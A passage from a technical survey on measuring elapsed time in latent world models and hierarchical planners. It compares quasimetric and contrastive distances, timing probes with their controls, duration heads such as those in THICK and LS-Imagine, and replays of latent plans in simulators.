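where a smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to the short gaps. In the 20-or-200 example, $\alpha = 10$ gives about 27 steps. As $\alpha$ approaches zero the answer approaches 20, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the mean of 110. One trained classifier can therefore supply both typical and short times.

A soft minimum over recorded gaps cannot find a route that no recording follows from end to end. Quasimetric methods can. A quasimetric is a distance that may differ between the two directions, as climbing a hill differs from descending it, but still obeys the triangle inequality, $d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, train a network that has this property by construction. If each transition costs one step, the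 training problem is

$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}\left[d(s,g)\right] \quad \text{subject to } d(s,s') \le 1 \text{ for every recorded transition } s \to s'.$$

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects separate until the shortest chain is tight, so the distance between them equals that chain's length. If one recording goes from A to B in 10 steps and another goes from B to C in 10, the method can learn that C is at most 20 steps from A, even though no recording goes from A to C.

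They tested the method on recordings of a car driven at random on a hill, a task small enough to compute the true shortest times. Of the methods they compared, only this one accurately recovered the pattern of those times. The derivation assumes that an action always has the same outcome in a given state. If a move works one time in ten, a single recorded success limits its learned distance to at most one step, so the learned time may be far too short.

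Contrastive methods learn to tell states that really follow a given state from states picked at random. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, use this to estimate a distance that remains a quasimetric when outcomes are random. For a fixed behaviour it is

$$d(s,g) = \ln \frac{p_\gamma(g \mid g)}{p_\gamma(g \mid s)},$$

where $p_\gamma(g \mid s)$ is the probability of finding the agent at $g$ after a geometrically distributed time. If the agent can choose its behaviour, the distance is the smallest value over all policies.

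This distance measures time only if the agent always takes exactly $H$ steps to reach $g$ and then stays there. In that case, $p_\gamma(g \mid s) = \gamma^H$, and dividing the distance by $\ln(1/\gamma)$ gives $H$. Otherwise, the distance depends on both how long the agent takes and how likely it is to arrive. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, if an agent arrives after 20 steps half the time and never arrives the other half, the converted distance is 89 steps. The method is therefore better suited to planning under uncertainty than to measuring time.

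The methods give very different answers for a pair of latents 20 or 200 steps apart. The contrastive figure assumes the agent stays in place once it arrives.

| Method | Answer (steps) |
|---|---|
| Squared error on $k$ (Hartikainen and colleagues) | 110 |
| Squared error on $\ln k$ | 63 |
| Classifier over time bins | 20 or 200, with equal probability |
| Soft minimum with $\alpha = 10$ (Hejna and colleagues) | 27 |
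| Contrastive distance with $\gamma = 0.99$, converted to steps (Myers and colleagues) | 74 |
| Quasimetric distance (Wang and colleagues) | 20 or fewer |

### Controls

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to elapsed time. Four controls reveal most of these reasons, and all four take little compute compared with training a world model.

A shuffled-label control assigns the recorded gaps to the pairs at random, retrains the probe and tests it on new pairs. The probe should do no better than always guessing the most common bin, and a higher score points to a leak between training and test data. To prevent leaks, each recording should go entirely into one set. *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (Man, Chen and Guo, 2026) splits its cube and two-room data by episode but its Push-T data by window, which can put neighbouring windows from one episode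 in both sets. A timing probe might then score higher by recognising the episode.

The way pairs are drawn can let a probe predict the gap from the starting state alone, and shuffling won't reveal this flaw. If the second moment is equally likely to be any later step of a 200-step episode, the average gap is about 90 steps for a start at step 20 but about 10 for a start at step 180, so a latent that shows how far the task has progressed also predicts the gap. A second probe trained only on the starting state measures this effect, and using only starts that leave room for the longest gap removes it. For planners with macro-actions, a probe trained only on the macro-action is equally informative. If most of the accuracy comes from the macro-action, the predictions are especially prone to error when the search picks vectors unlike those in training.

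A comparable probe trained on the raw images provides a baseline. A latent computed from an image can't contain more information than the image, so if the probe scores better on latents, the encoder has made the timing cues easier to read. If it scores better on images, the encoder has discarded cues or made them harder to read. If both score equally well, the cues may be visible in the scene, and the result is weak evidence about the world model.

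The probe should be tested on recordings of agents that did not contribute training data, and at new playback speeds. Speed is the harder test because playing a recording at double speed halves every duration but leaves the frames at both ends of each gap unchanged. A probe that sees only those two frames must therefore give the same answer as before. It could adjust only if the latents or the macro-action showed how fast the agent was moving.

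LeWorldModel's latents contain little information about joint velocity. In the cube task, the correlation between predicted and true joint velocities was 0.10 with a linear probe and 0.39 with a neural network probe. For DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder, the network probe reached 0.85. Maes and colleagues credit the pretraining, but a still image shows a robot's pose and not its motion, so the probe was probably estimating speed from pose. That works only while the robot keeps moving as it did in the recordings.

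Scoring the probe separately on encoded and predicted latents shows how much accuracy is lost through the predictor. For encoded latents, both states come from real images. For predicted latents, the world model starts from a real state and predicts the end state from the recorded actions, so the true elapsed time is still known. Cheung and He made a similar comparison for positions and angles. During training, Man and colleagues use a network to estimate physical states from both kinds of latent and penalise its errors on each, so the world model learns to keep those states readable in its predictions too.

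Neither score covers the macro-actions that a search invents, because no recording shows how long they last. Researchers can still test a probe on real plans if the planner lists its actions. In the model of Du and colleagues, every jump has a known length even when the search chose its actions, so a researcher can hide that length from the probe and check the probe's estimate against it. With HWM, a researcher would have to carry out the plan to learn the length.

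### Interpreting the score

A probe's estimates can correlate perfectly with the true durations and still be wrong, for example if each estimate is half the true value. Maes and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch for a linear probe of the agent's location in Push-T. The correlation was 0.977 on DINO-WM and 0.974 on LeWorldModel, but the squared error was 1.888 on DINO-WM and 0.052 on LeWorldModel. Timing results should therefore include the error in steps or seconds alongside any correlation.

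If the probe fails, that shows only that this probe can't decode the duration from this data. A larger network might succeed, as with the block's angle, or the probe might need more than two states. Man and colleagues' network processes the latents in order and keeps a running memory of them, and a timing probe built the same way could use the earlier waypoints of a plan. The probe may also fail because two states don't always determine the time between them.

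If the probe succeeds, elapsed time can be worked out from the latents, but the planner may not use that information. In the two-room task, for example, probes recovered the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latents as accurately as from those of PLDM, a rival model, with a correlation of 0.996 for both, yet PLDM planned better. Maes and colleagues conclude that the difference in planning must come from something else, such as the dynamics model or the planning procedure.

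There is even less reason to expect HWM to use elapsed time, because its plan scores don't depend on it. A researcher could test whether a planner uses elapsed time by altering the latents so that the probe's output changes but the decoded positions don't, then checking whether the planner picks a different plan. The result doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how long a plan takes, because a probe can estimate that accurately even if the planner doesn't use elapsed time.

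## Models that output a duration for each jump

A duration head is built into a world model and outputs a duration for each jump, whereas a probe estimates elapsed time from the latent states of a finished model. Adding the head's outputs over a plan gives the plan's predicted time span. The total's reliability depends on what the training labels measure and on whether the head predicts an average or a full distribution.

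### Expected durations in option models

Duration heads have a precedent in the theory of options. A discounted planner can include an option's duration in the discount factor, as Sutton and colleagues did, but an agent that doesn't discount has to represent duration separately. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) studies an agent that maximises its average reward per step in a task that never ends. If the agent can earn $\bar r$ per step on average, an option that takes $l$ steps and collects a total reward of $r$ is worth $r - \bar r\, l$ plus the value of the state in which it ends. The option model therefore predicts the probability of each end state, the expected total reward and the expected duration.

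Wan and colleagues can learn the expected duration $m(s,o)$ without timing an option from start to finish, because it satisfies

$$m(s,o) = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[(1-\beta(s'))\,m(s',o)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option stops there. Each step adds one to the count, plus the expected remaining time if the option continues. For an option that stops with probability 0.1 in every state, $m = 1 + 0.9m$, so $m = 10$. After each step, the learning rule moves the estimate for the current state a little towards the right-hand side. An interrupted option therefore still contributes all the steps it completed, and the agent can even learn about options it never runs, provided it sometimes takes the same actions. The result is only a mean. A mean is enough for this planner, because the cost $\bar r\, l$ is proportional to the duration.

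The expected-length model, set out in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), brings a mean duration into discounted planning. Instead of the joint distribution of end state and duration, it keeps the mean duration $\mu$ and the probability of each end state, and combines them as

$$\gamma^{\mu}\, p(s' \mid s, o).$$

If the joint model covers durations up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, it needs about $|S|^2/(1-\gamma)$ parameters for each option, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The expected-length model needs about $2|S|^2$, which is 50 times fewer at $\gamma = 0.99$. Its parameters can be estimated by running the option many times and recording where each run ends and how long it takes.

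The expected-length model is less accurate when durations vary. In one example from *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, an option arrives in two steps about half the time and otherwise takes a slower route on which it can get stuck, but the model treats every run as five steps. The thesis proves a bound on the resulting error in value, and the bound loosens as the variance of the duration grows. Because $\gamma^k$ is convex in $k$, the overall discount at the mean duration is never larger than the mean discount, so the model undervalues options with variable durations.

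Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, use the expected-length model with learned latent states. One of their agents is a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with eight options that each move it a set distance in one direction. The agent stores the duration $\tau_i$ of each option it runs, and a network learns to predict $\tau_i$ by minimising the squared error, so its prediction is again a mean. The network's inputs describe the current state, the option about to run and the previous transition, but not the state in which the option will end. An option that could end quickly in one place or slowly in another therefore gets a single predicted duration. This would matter for an option such as "find the key", though perhaps little for a robot that always walks the same distance.

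A semi-Markov model can also take the duration as an input. A neural ordinary differential equation uses a network $f$ to output the rate at which the latent state changes, and integrating that rate gives the state after any length of time:

$$z(t+\tau) = z(t) + \int_0^{\tau} f\big(z(t+u), a\big)\,du.$$

A model that takes a jump's duration as input suits recordings with irregular gaps between observations, such as HWM's robot videos, which have many different frame rates. It can predict where the agent will be after 1.7 seconds, for example, but a separate component has to predict that the jump will last 1.7 seconds.

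### THICK and the time to the next event

Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, present THICK, a world model whose jumps end at events. Its low level advances one step at a time. Part of the low-level latent state is a vector of 16 numbers called the context, $c_t$. Training penalises every change in the context, so it tends to change only when something important happens, such as when the agent picks up a key or a robot grabs a door handle. The high-level model jumps to the next change. For a moment $t$, the target time and the elapsed time are

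$$\tau(t) = \min\{\tau > t : c_\tau \neq c_{\tau-1} \text{ or the episode ends at } \tau\}, \qquad \Delta(t) = \tau(t) - t.$$

If the context changes at steps 12 and 30, the label is 7 at step 5, 18 at step 12 and 5 at step 25. A program can compute these labels from the low-level model's output, so nobody has to annotate the recordings.

A high-level action $A_t$ distinguishes between the events that could come next. It is one of three or five categories, depending on the environment. During training, an encoder picks the category using the state that actually followed. During evaluation, a second network proposes a category from the current state alone. The high-level model takes $A_t$, the context and $z_t$, the rest of the latent state it uses. It predicts the situation just before the context changes, the reward collected on the way and the elapsed time $\hat\Delta$. The low-level model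 then takes one step from the predicted situation to find the new context, and another jump can start from there.

THICK needs $\hat\Delta$ in order to discount whatever lies beyond the jump. Its long-horizon value estimate is

$$V^{\text{long}}(s_t) = \hat r_{t:\tau} + \gamma^{\hat\Delta}\big(\hat r_{\tau} + \hat\gamma_{\tau}\, v(c_\tau, z_\tau)\big),$$

where $\hat r_{t:\tau}$ is the discounted reward during the jump, $\hat r_\tau$ is the reward at its end and $v$ is a learned value. The predicted discount $\hat\gamma_\tau$ is zero if the episode ends there. One version of the agent, THICK Dreamer, uses this estimate to train a policy that chooses single actions. Another, THICK PlaNet, searches over sequences of high-level actions and discounts each jump in the same way. Adding up the values of $\hat\Delta$ in the chosen sequence gives the plan's predicted span.

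Gumbsch and colleagues found that THICK Dreamer matched or outperformed its one-level counterpart on existing and new benchmark tasks in MiniHack, a framework for dungeon-game tasks. This is weak evidence that the durations are accurate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, predicting 40 steps instead of 20 lowers $\gamma^{\hat\Delta}$ from 0.82 to 0.67, but THICK Dreamer gives the long-horizon estimate a weight of only 10%. Even if all the reward lies beyond the jump, the combined estimate falls by only about 2%.

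For robot-arm tasks, Gumbsch and colleagues trained the model on recordings of an agent that explored without a task. They found elapsed time hard to predict from this data and cut the weight of the time loss to a tenth of its usual value. These were the tasks where THICK PlaNet planned with its jumps, so the agent that relied on multi-jump plans was trained with little weight on predicting durations.

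The latent state may also not show how much of an interval has passed. In MiniHack, the agent sees only two cells in each direction, and Gumbsch and colleagues note that its views along a long corridor are often the same or similar. Suppose a corridor takes 20 steps to cross and $z_t$ looks the same throughout. The labels along it run from 20 down to 1, so a head that outputs their mean would give 10.5 everywhere, including at the entrance, where a jump would normally start.

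The duration of a jump depends partly on the penalty on context changes, because a stronger penalty makes the changes rarer and the jumps longer. Gumbsch and colleagues tuned this penalty separately for each group of tasks, and the distribution of gaps between changes also differed from task to task. The number of jumps in a THICK plan therefore can't substitute for the predicted durations.

### LS-Imagine and jumps towards a target

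*Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LS-Imagine, an agent that plays Minecraft from camera images. It improves its policy on sequences of up to 15 imagined transitions. Most of these are single steps, but when a promising target such as a tree is visible in the distance, the model can jump to a state where the agent is close to it. An interval predictor then uses the latent states before and after the jump to estimate the number of steps the jump spans, $\hat\Delta$, and the reward collected on the way, $\hat G$.

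Both numbers enter the return that the agent learns to maximise:

$$R_t = \hat c_t\Big\{\hat G_{t+1} + \gamma^{\hat\Delta_{t+1}}\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(\hat s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat c_t$ predicts whether the episode continues, $v$ is the learned value of a state, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between that value and the return computed further along the sequence. For a single step, $\hat\Delta = 1$ and $\hat G$ is the ordinary reward.

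The labels are harder to make than THICK's, because the state after the jump comes from an edited image that the agent never observed. The procedure is as follows:

1. A network scores each part of the current image for its relevance to the task, which produces an affordance map. If the map has an unusually distinct peak by the standards of earlier images, a jump starts at this moment.
2. A program crops the image around the high-scoring region, to imitate the view after the agent has walked there. The cropped image serves as the end of the jump.
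3. The program computes an intrinsic reward for the cropped image, which is high if the relevant region lies near the centre of the view.
4. The program looks through the agent's later experience for a real state whose intrinsic reward is at least as high. The number of steps to that state is the label $\Delta'$, and the discounted reward along the way is the label $G'$.

The label therefore measures the time until the agent has any view that scores as well as the imagined one, and that view may show something else. If the agent turns around and finds another tree beside it, a jump to the distant tree gets a label of a few steps. If the agent wanders before approaching the tree, the label includes the wandering. Jumps without a match get no label. If the training data omit those jumps, the labels describe only successful approaches, a problem that probes share.

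The predicted intervals also depend on the agent's skill. They gradually fell as the agent learned to harvest logs, which Li and colleagues attribute to a better policy that needed fewer steps. They consider this useful because it keeps the estimated return close to what the current policy would earn. An interval recorded early in training is therefore out of date later. The jump also takes no action as an input, so the predictor cannot distinguish between ways of reaching the tree unless the latent states encode the difference.

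Imagined sequences with at least one jump had 1.02 jumps on average. A sequence with 14 single steps and one jump covers $14 + \hat\Delta$ environment steps, so almost all the uncertainty about its span comes from the jump's predicted duration, $\hat\Delta$. LS-Imagine uses these sequences only to train its policy and doesn't search over jumps while it plays. The total therefore measures how far ahead the imagined training sequences extend, not the length of a plan that the agent is about to carry out.

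LS-Imagine harvested logs in 81% of attempts, compared with 53% for Dreamer, the agent it builds on. This comparison tests the jumps, the affordance maps and the extra reward together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the interval predictor.

### Means and distributions

THICK and LS-Imagine both train their duration outputs by minimising the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p(\Delta)$, where $p(\Delta)$ is the probability the model assigns to the true duration. What the model learns depends on the form of $p$. If it outputs the centre of a Gaussian with a fixed width, this loss equals the squared error up to scale and a constant, and the model learns a mean. If it also outputs the width, it learns a mean and a spread. If it outputs a probability for each of many time bins, it learns a distribution that can have several peaks.

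The published losses are compatible with all three forms. Li and colleagues describe their output as an expected number of steps, and both systems use a single $\hat\Delta$ in each value estimate. Someone who wants a range for the duration would have to check the released code and perhaps retrain the head.

| Model | The duration depends on | Training rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | state and option | one-step recursion | mean |
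| *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* | state and option | average over complete runs | mean |
| Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris | latent state, option and previous transition | squared error | mean |
| THICK (Gumbsch and colleagues) | latent state and high-level action | negative log-likelihood | mean or distribution |
| LS-Imagine (Li and colleagues) | latent states before and after the jump | negative log-likelihood | mean or distribution |

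### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a jump takes 10 steps with probability 0.9 and 1,000 steps with probability 0.1, perhaps because a robot sometimes drops the object it is carrying and has to search for it. The mean is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 109$ steps.

A head that a designer tunes to give accurate discounted values would output a much smaller number. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discount is

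$$0.9 \times 0.99^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.814,$$

which is also the discount for a jump that always takes about 20 steps. The 1,000-step outcome adds almost nothing to the sum, so it could last 10,000 steps and the answer would still be 20. The figure also changes with the discount factor, although the jump stays the same:

| Summary of the same jump | Steps |
|---|---|
| Median | 10 |
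| Fixed duration with the same expected discount, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 11 |
| Fixed duration with the same expected discount, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 20 |
| Fixed duration with the same expected discount, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 75 |
| Mean | 109 |
| 95th percentile | 1,000 |

All of these figures are correct, but they have different uses. An agent that maximises average reward needs the mean, and a discounting agent needs one of the fixed equivalents. Someone who wants to know whether the robot will finish within 200 steps needs the probability of the long outcome, which none of these figures gives alone.

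Discounting and measuring time can conflict when designers improve a duration head. If a discounting planner uses the true mean of 109, it applies a discount of $0.99^{109} \approx 0.33$ instead of the correct 0.81 and undervalues the jump. Adjusting the head to output 20 would improve the planner's choices but make the head less accurate as a measure of time. A model that serves both purposes should output the duration and the discount separately, or a distribution from which a program can compute both.

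A mean and standard deviation are not enough either. The standard deviation for this jump is 297 steps. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation assigns a 36% probability to negative durations and only about 0.1% to durations of 1,000 steps or more, which occur 10% of the time.

The difference grows over a plan with several jumps. If the durations of five such jumps vary independently, the plan takes 50 steps with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and at least 1,040 steps otherwise. Five times the discount-based figure is about 102 steps, so the plan would pass a check based on that figure under a 200-step limit, even though it would exceed the limit 41% of the time.

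### Intervals that the data cut short

The way labels treat unfinished intervals can also make a head learn the wrong distribution. THICK's definition of $\tau(t)$ ends an interval at a context change or at the end of the episode. Gumbsch and colleagues apply the episode rule only in MiniHack, where an episode can end early if the agent succeeds or dies.

Suppose the agent starts 30 steps from a door and a monster kills it after 12 steps. The label of 12 is correct as the length of that jump, because nothing follows it, but it is far too short as an estimate of the time needed to reach the door. The high-level action can separate the two cases if it has different categories for deaths and opened doors.

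Time limits can distort the duration labels, because they stop episodes that would otherwise have continued. The MiniHack tasks have limits of 200 or 400 steps. If the end-of-episode flag also marks these limits, unfinished intervals enter the training data as if they were complete. For example, if an event always takes 100 steps but a quarter of the episodes stop after 40, the labels average 85 steps.

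A further bias, toward short durations, affects THICK in every environment. Training uses sequences of 50 steps, and the labelling procedure discards any interval still open at the end of a sequence, so no label can exceed 49 steps. If a sequence can start anywhere in a recording, a moment 10 steps before a context change gets a label from 40 of its 50 possible positions in the sequence, while a moment 40 steps before a change gets one from only 10. If these two gaps were equally common, the true mean would be 25 steps, but the labels would average 16.

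Longer training sequences would reduce this bias. Designers could also keep each unfinished interval as a lower bound on the duration, as statisticians do with censored runs. The recursion of Wan and colleagues is another remedy, because it learns from single steps and doesn't need complete intervals. At a time limit, it would have to add the expected remaining duration from the last state instead of treating the option as finished.

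### Heads that output a distribution

A duration head can output a distribution in at least three ways. The simplest is to assign a probability to each of several time bins, as in the probes described earlier. With bins that double in width, the head would assign the 10-or-1,000 jump a 90% probability in the bin for 8–15 steps and 10% in the bin for 512–1,023. The steps-remaining predictor of Ghasemipour and colleagues outputs a similar distribution, although it isn't part of a jumpy world model.

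Another option is to output quantiles. To learn the quantile at level $q$, the head outputs a number $u$ and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \begin{cases} q\,(k-u) & \text{if } k \ge u,\\ (1-q)\,(u-k) & \text{if } k < u,\end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the true duration. At $q = 0.95$, an underestimate costs 19 times as much as an overestimate of the same size. The best output is therefore the duration that a jump exceeds only 5% of the time. For the 10-or-1,000 jump, this is 1,000 steps. Quantiles suit questions about deadlines, but a few of them can hide the shape of the distribution between them.

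A head can also output a hazard $h_k$, the probability that the jump ends at step $k$ given that it has lasted that long. The probability of each duration then follows from

$$P(\tau = k) = h_k \prod_{j<k} (1-h_j).$$

A hazard head outputs the probability that a jump ends at each step, given that it has not ended earlier. Unlike in geometric horizon models, this probability can change from step to step. If a jump takes 10 steps with probability 0.9 and 1,000 steps otherwise, the hazard is 0.9 at step 10, 1 at step 1,000 and zero at every other step. Unfinished intervals can help train a hazard head, since each step on which the jump did not end is evidence about the hazard at that step. One output per step would be wasteful for long jumps, so designers can define hazards over bins that widen with time.

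A program can estimate the span of a whole plan by drawing a duration for each jump, adding the draws and repeating this many times. Adding the jumps' mean durations gives the mean of the total, but this doesn't work for high quantiles. For five independent jumps that each last either 10 or 1,000 steps, the 95th percentiles add up to 5,000 steps, while the 95th percentile of the total is 2,030 steps, or two long jumps and three short ones.

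The assumption that jump durations are independent may be wrong, because a robot with a weak battery, for example, may be slow on every jump. In the extreme case, the five jumps are either all long or all short, and the plan takes 5,000 steps 10% of the time. Independent draws would produce that total once in 100,000 plans. The head can capture this dependence only if its inputs contain information about the cause, such as the state of the battery.

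### Adding a head to an existing planner

HWM's designers could add a duration head with little extra data, because it could use the same labels and inputs as the probe described earlier. They would have to decide whether to let the time loss update the rest of the model. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris hold their encoder fixed while they train the duration network, and THICK's time loss updates only the high-level model. Like a probe, a head trained on fixed latent states can use only the timing information those states already contain. LS-Imagine trains its whole world model with the interval loss included, so the latent states can learn to retain this information. If the time loss also updated HWM's action encoder, the encoder would be less likely to give a quick chunk and a slow chunk the same macro-action. This could also change which plans the search finds, so the designers would need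 to test planning again.

A head that is accurate on recorded jumps may still be wrong about the jumps that a planner chooses. It outputs a duration for any macro-action, including vectors that correspond to no real behaviour, and a search for quick plans will tend to find jumps whose durations the head underestimates. THICK has a related weakness. Gumbsch and colleagues note that the outcomes its high-level actions distinguish depend on the world as well as on the agent's policy. If one high-level action comes to represent the 10-step outcome and another the 1,000-step outcome, a search can select the quick one as though the agent could choose which outcome occurs. The plan's predicted span would then be too short, even though each predicted duration was accurate for its high-level action.

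Held-out recordings can partly test the head's duration predictions. Among jumps that the head assigns a 90% chance of finishing within 50 steps, about 90% should finish in that time. The test should include slower agents and unfamiliar layouts. Checking the head on new macro-actions from the search requires carrying out the plan, as it does with probes.

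## Replaying latent plans in a simulator

The most direct way to learn how long a latent plan takes is to execute it and time it. This method, called a grounded rollout, works even for macro-actions unlike any in the training data, where probes and duration heads are least reliable. A simulator makes it practical because a program can reset the simulator to the same starting state hundreds of times. The measured time is the plan's executed span with one particular low-level controller.

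### The procedure

A replay needs a latent plan $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H$, a controller that can pursue a latent state, and a simulator whose state a program can save and restore.

1. Save the simulator's full state, run the planner once from that state, and store the waypoints.
2. Restore the saved state, choose a random seed and set the step counter $n$ to zero.
3. Give the controller the first waypoint. At each step the controller turns the current observation into an action, and the simulator advances by one environment step.
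4. After each step, apply an arrival test. If it passes, record the step as $n_i$ and give the controller the next waypoint.
5. Stop when the agent arrives at the last waypoint or when $n$ reaches a time limit $L$. If the limit comes first, record which waypoint the agent was pursuing.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with other seeds, then repeat the whole procedure from other starting states.

A completed run gives the duration of every jump, $k_i = n_i - n_{i-1}$ with $n_0 = 0$, and the span of the plan, $n_H$. The program should also record when the agent first reaches the goal, which may happen before the last waypoint or not at all.

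The saved state must include velocities and contacts, because two scenes with the same camera image can unfold differently. If a simulator can't save its state, a program can reset it and replay a recording up to the right moment. *Dream What I Can* (2026) uses this method to test whether its robot planner, DreamCan, can get from one recorded subgoal to the next.

Freezing the plan means fixing the waypoints but not the individual actions. If a researcher fixed the actions too, the duration would be the length of the action list, and the replay could show only whether the agent arrives. The plans of Farebrother and colleagues switch policies at random times instead of on arrival, so a faithful replay would draw those times at random. Because each policy in their experiments aims at a subgoal, a researcher could switch on arrival instead, but the replay would then time a different plan.

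### When the agent has arrived

For a latent planner, the natural arrival test compares the encoded observation with the waypoint:

$$\|E(o_n) - \hat z_i\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ has no obvious physical meaning, but recordings can help to set it. Each recorded jump has a known end state, so a researcher can measure the distance between that state and the model's prediction. If $\varepsilon$ is the 95th percentile of those distances, the test passes at the true end of about 95% of recorded jumps. $\varepsilon$ should also be well below the usual distance between neighbouring waypoints, or the test will pass before the agent has moved.

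A physical test is easier to interpret. *Dream What I Can* counts a segment as successful if the objects that matter for the task come within 5 cm of their positions at the next subgoal. *PredActor* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot control, defines arrival as the first time the robot comes within 0.6 m of the target. These tests need a target position, which can be obtained from a latent waypoint only with a decoder or a probe, so any error in that step affects the measured time.

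Tightening the threshold can lengthen the measured time considerably. Suppose a controller slows down as it approaches its target, so that the remaining distance is $d\,e^{-t/\tau}$. It comes within $\varepsilon$ of the target after

$$t = \tau \ln\frac{d}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $d = 40$ cm and $\tau = 1$ second, a 5 cm threshold gives 2.1 seconds and a 1 cm threshold gives 3.7 seconds. If the controller always stops 2 cm short, it never meets the 1 cm threshold. Since the choice of threshold is partly subjective, it makes sense to replay the plan with several thresholds and publish all the times.

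First entry can also count an agent that shoots past the target. *PredActor* counts a robot as recovered from a push only after it has stayed within set limits for 25 consecutive steps. A similar rule for waypoints would exclude overshoots, but it might also make the agent pause at every waypoint. HWM's agent never has to arrive at a waypoint, because it replaces its plan after a fixed number of steps. A replay that requires arrival may therefore take longer than the agent would in normal use.

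### The controller's share of the time

If a plan's waypoints lie along a one-metre path, a controller that moves the arm at 20 cm a second finishes in 5 seconds, and one that moves it at 5 cm a second takes 20 seconds to execute the same plan. The slower controller lengthens the executed span but doesn't change how far ahead the planner predicted.

A replay meant to estimate when a robot will finish should use the controller the robot will use. A replay with any controller is only indirect evidence of how far ahead a planner looks. On Push-T, for example, HWM's training data suggest that a five-jump plan covers about 59 steps, even if the low-level planner takes 125 steps to carry it out.

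A completed replay puts an upper limit on the shortest possible time. If an agent gets from one state to another in 80 steps, the shortest route under the same conditions takes at most 80 steps and could take far fewer. In 200 deliberately imperfect demonstrations, *Dream What I Can* compared the elapsed time between pairs of frames with the shortest time that any path through the data allowed. The more a demonstration wandered, the worse its elapsed time was as a guide to the shortest time. Replay time would have the same problem if the controller wandered.

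### Letting the agent replan

If the agent may replan, the replay measures how long the agent's behaviour takes, instead of how long a particular plan takes. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which a two-level agent crosses a grid. One version keeps each subgoal until reaching it, and another chooses a new subgoal at every frame. If nothing unexpected happens, both take 12 frames. If a random event moves the agent off its path, the version that keeps its subgoal still takes 12 frames, but the other finds a shorter route and takes 10.

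How often an agent replans can also affect whether it reaches its goal. In the large maze, one policy that Farebrother and colleagues tested, which imitates recorded behaviour, succeeded 73% of the time when the planner ran at every step and 38% when it ran every five steps. A time measured with a frozen plan may therefore poorly predict how long an agent that replans often will take.

Freezing the plan is still the right choice for checking a predicted span, because the prediction was about that plan. Some planners do roughly this. The agent in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) works through its latent subgoals in order, and its design limits the number of environment steps between consecutive subgoals. With four jumps of at most 25 steps, for instance, the implied span would be at most 100 steps. If a replay took 140 steps, either the controller was slower than the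 recorded behaviour or the search had chosen subgoals too far apart.

### Time limits and failed runs

Some runs never finish, so every replay needs a time limit. That limit affects any average that includes unfinished runs. In *OSCAR* (2026), a simulated robot has to find its way past obstacles that may or may not move, and a run that fails to reach the goal within 3,600 seconds counts as 3,600 seconds. The paper attributes one baseline's poor mean time to this rule. Suppose 90% of runs take 300 seconds and the rest never reach the goal. The mean is 630 seconds with a limit of 3,600 seconds and 450 with a limit of 1,800, although the robot behaves identically. It is safer to record an unfinished run as "more than 3,600 seconds", a lower bound that methods for censored data can use.

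Unfinished runs can be common, as the Push-T results in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (HWM) show. HWM gives the agent a budget that depends on the distance to the goal, measured in recorded steps.

| Distance to goal | Budget (environment steps) | Budget divided by distance | Success | No success within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 2.0 | 89% | 11% |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 78% | 22% |
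| 75 | 125 | 1.7 | 61% | 39% |

At distance 75, 39% of runs have no arrival time because they didn't succeed within the 125-step budget, and they might have succeeded later or never. The other 61% succeeded within 125 steps, but the number of steps they took can't be determined from the success rate. The budget is also tighter relative to the distance, which could explain part of the drop from 78% to 61%. Since the agent replanned every 25 steps, these figures describe HWM in normal use, not replays of frozen plans.

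A run that fails at the 125-step limit might just have been slow, with the agent pushing the block in the right direction and 15 steps from finishing. It might also never have finished, because the agent had wedged the block against a wall or kept undoing its own progress. The success rate counts both as failures, so it doesn't distinguish a run that would have finished just after the limit from one that has no finite duration.

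*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark that times real robots, records a timeout as an unfinished run that might have succeeded later, and a hard failure as an infinite time. This generously assumes that a timed-out robot was still making progress, which researchers can test in a simulator by raising the limit. If doubling HWM's budget raised success from 61% to 75%, for example, slow runs would account for at least 14 percentage points of the original 39% failure rate. In a deterministic simulation, if the full state of the simulator and the controller, including any random-number generator, repeats exactly, that proves the run is in a loop and will never reach its goal.

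### Plans that the controller cannot follow

A replay can also fail because of the waypoints. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* sorts high-level plans into three classes:

- invalid plans, whose waypoints don't lie on a feasible path to the goal;
- valid plans with waypoints that the low-level planner can't reach;
- valid plans with waypoints that it can reach.

Only a plan with reachable waypoints gives a complete and useful time. An invalid plan may still pass several arrival tests, for example if its waypoints are easy to reach but lead into a dead end, so the replay can give a time for a plan that doesn't work. If a valid plan has waypoints this controller can't reach, the replay times out, but it might finish with another controller. A typical example is a waypoint behind an obstacle, where the arm has to back away first. A low-level planner that looks two actions ahead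 may not choose that move because the benefit comes later.

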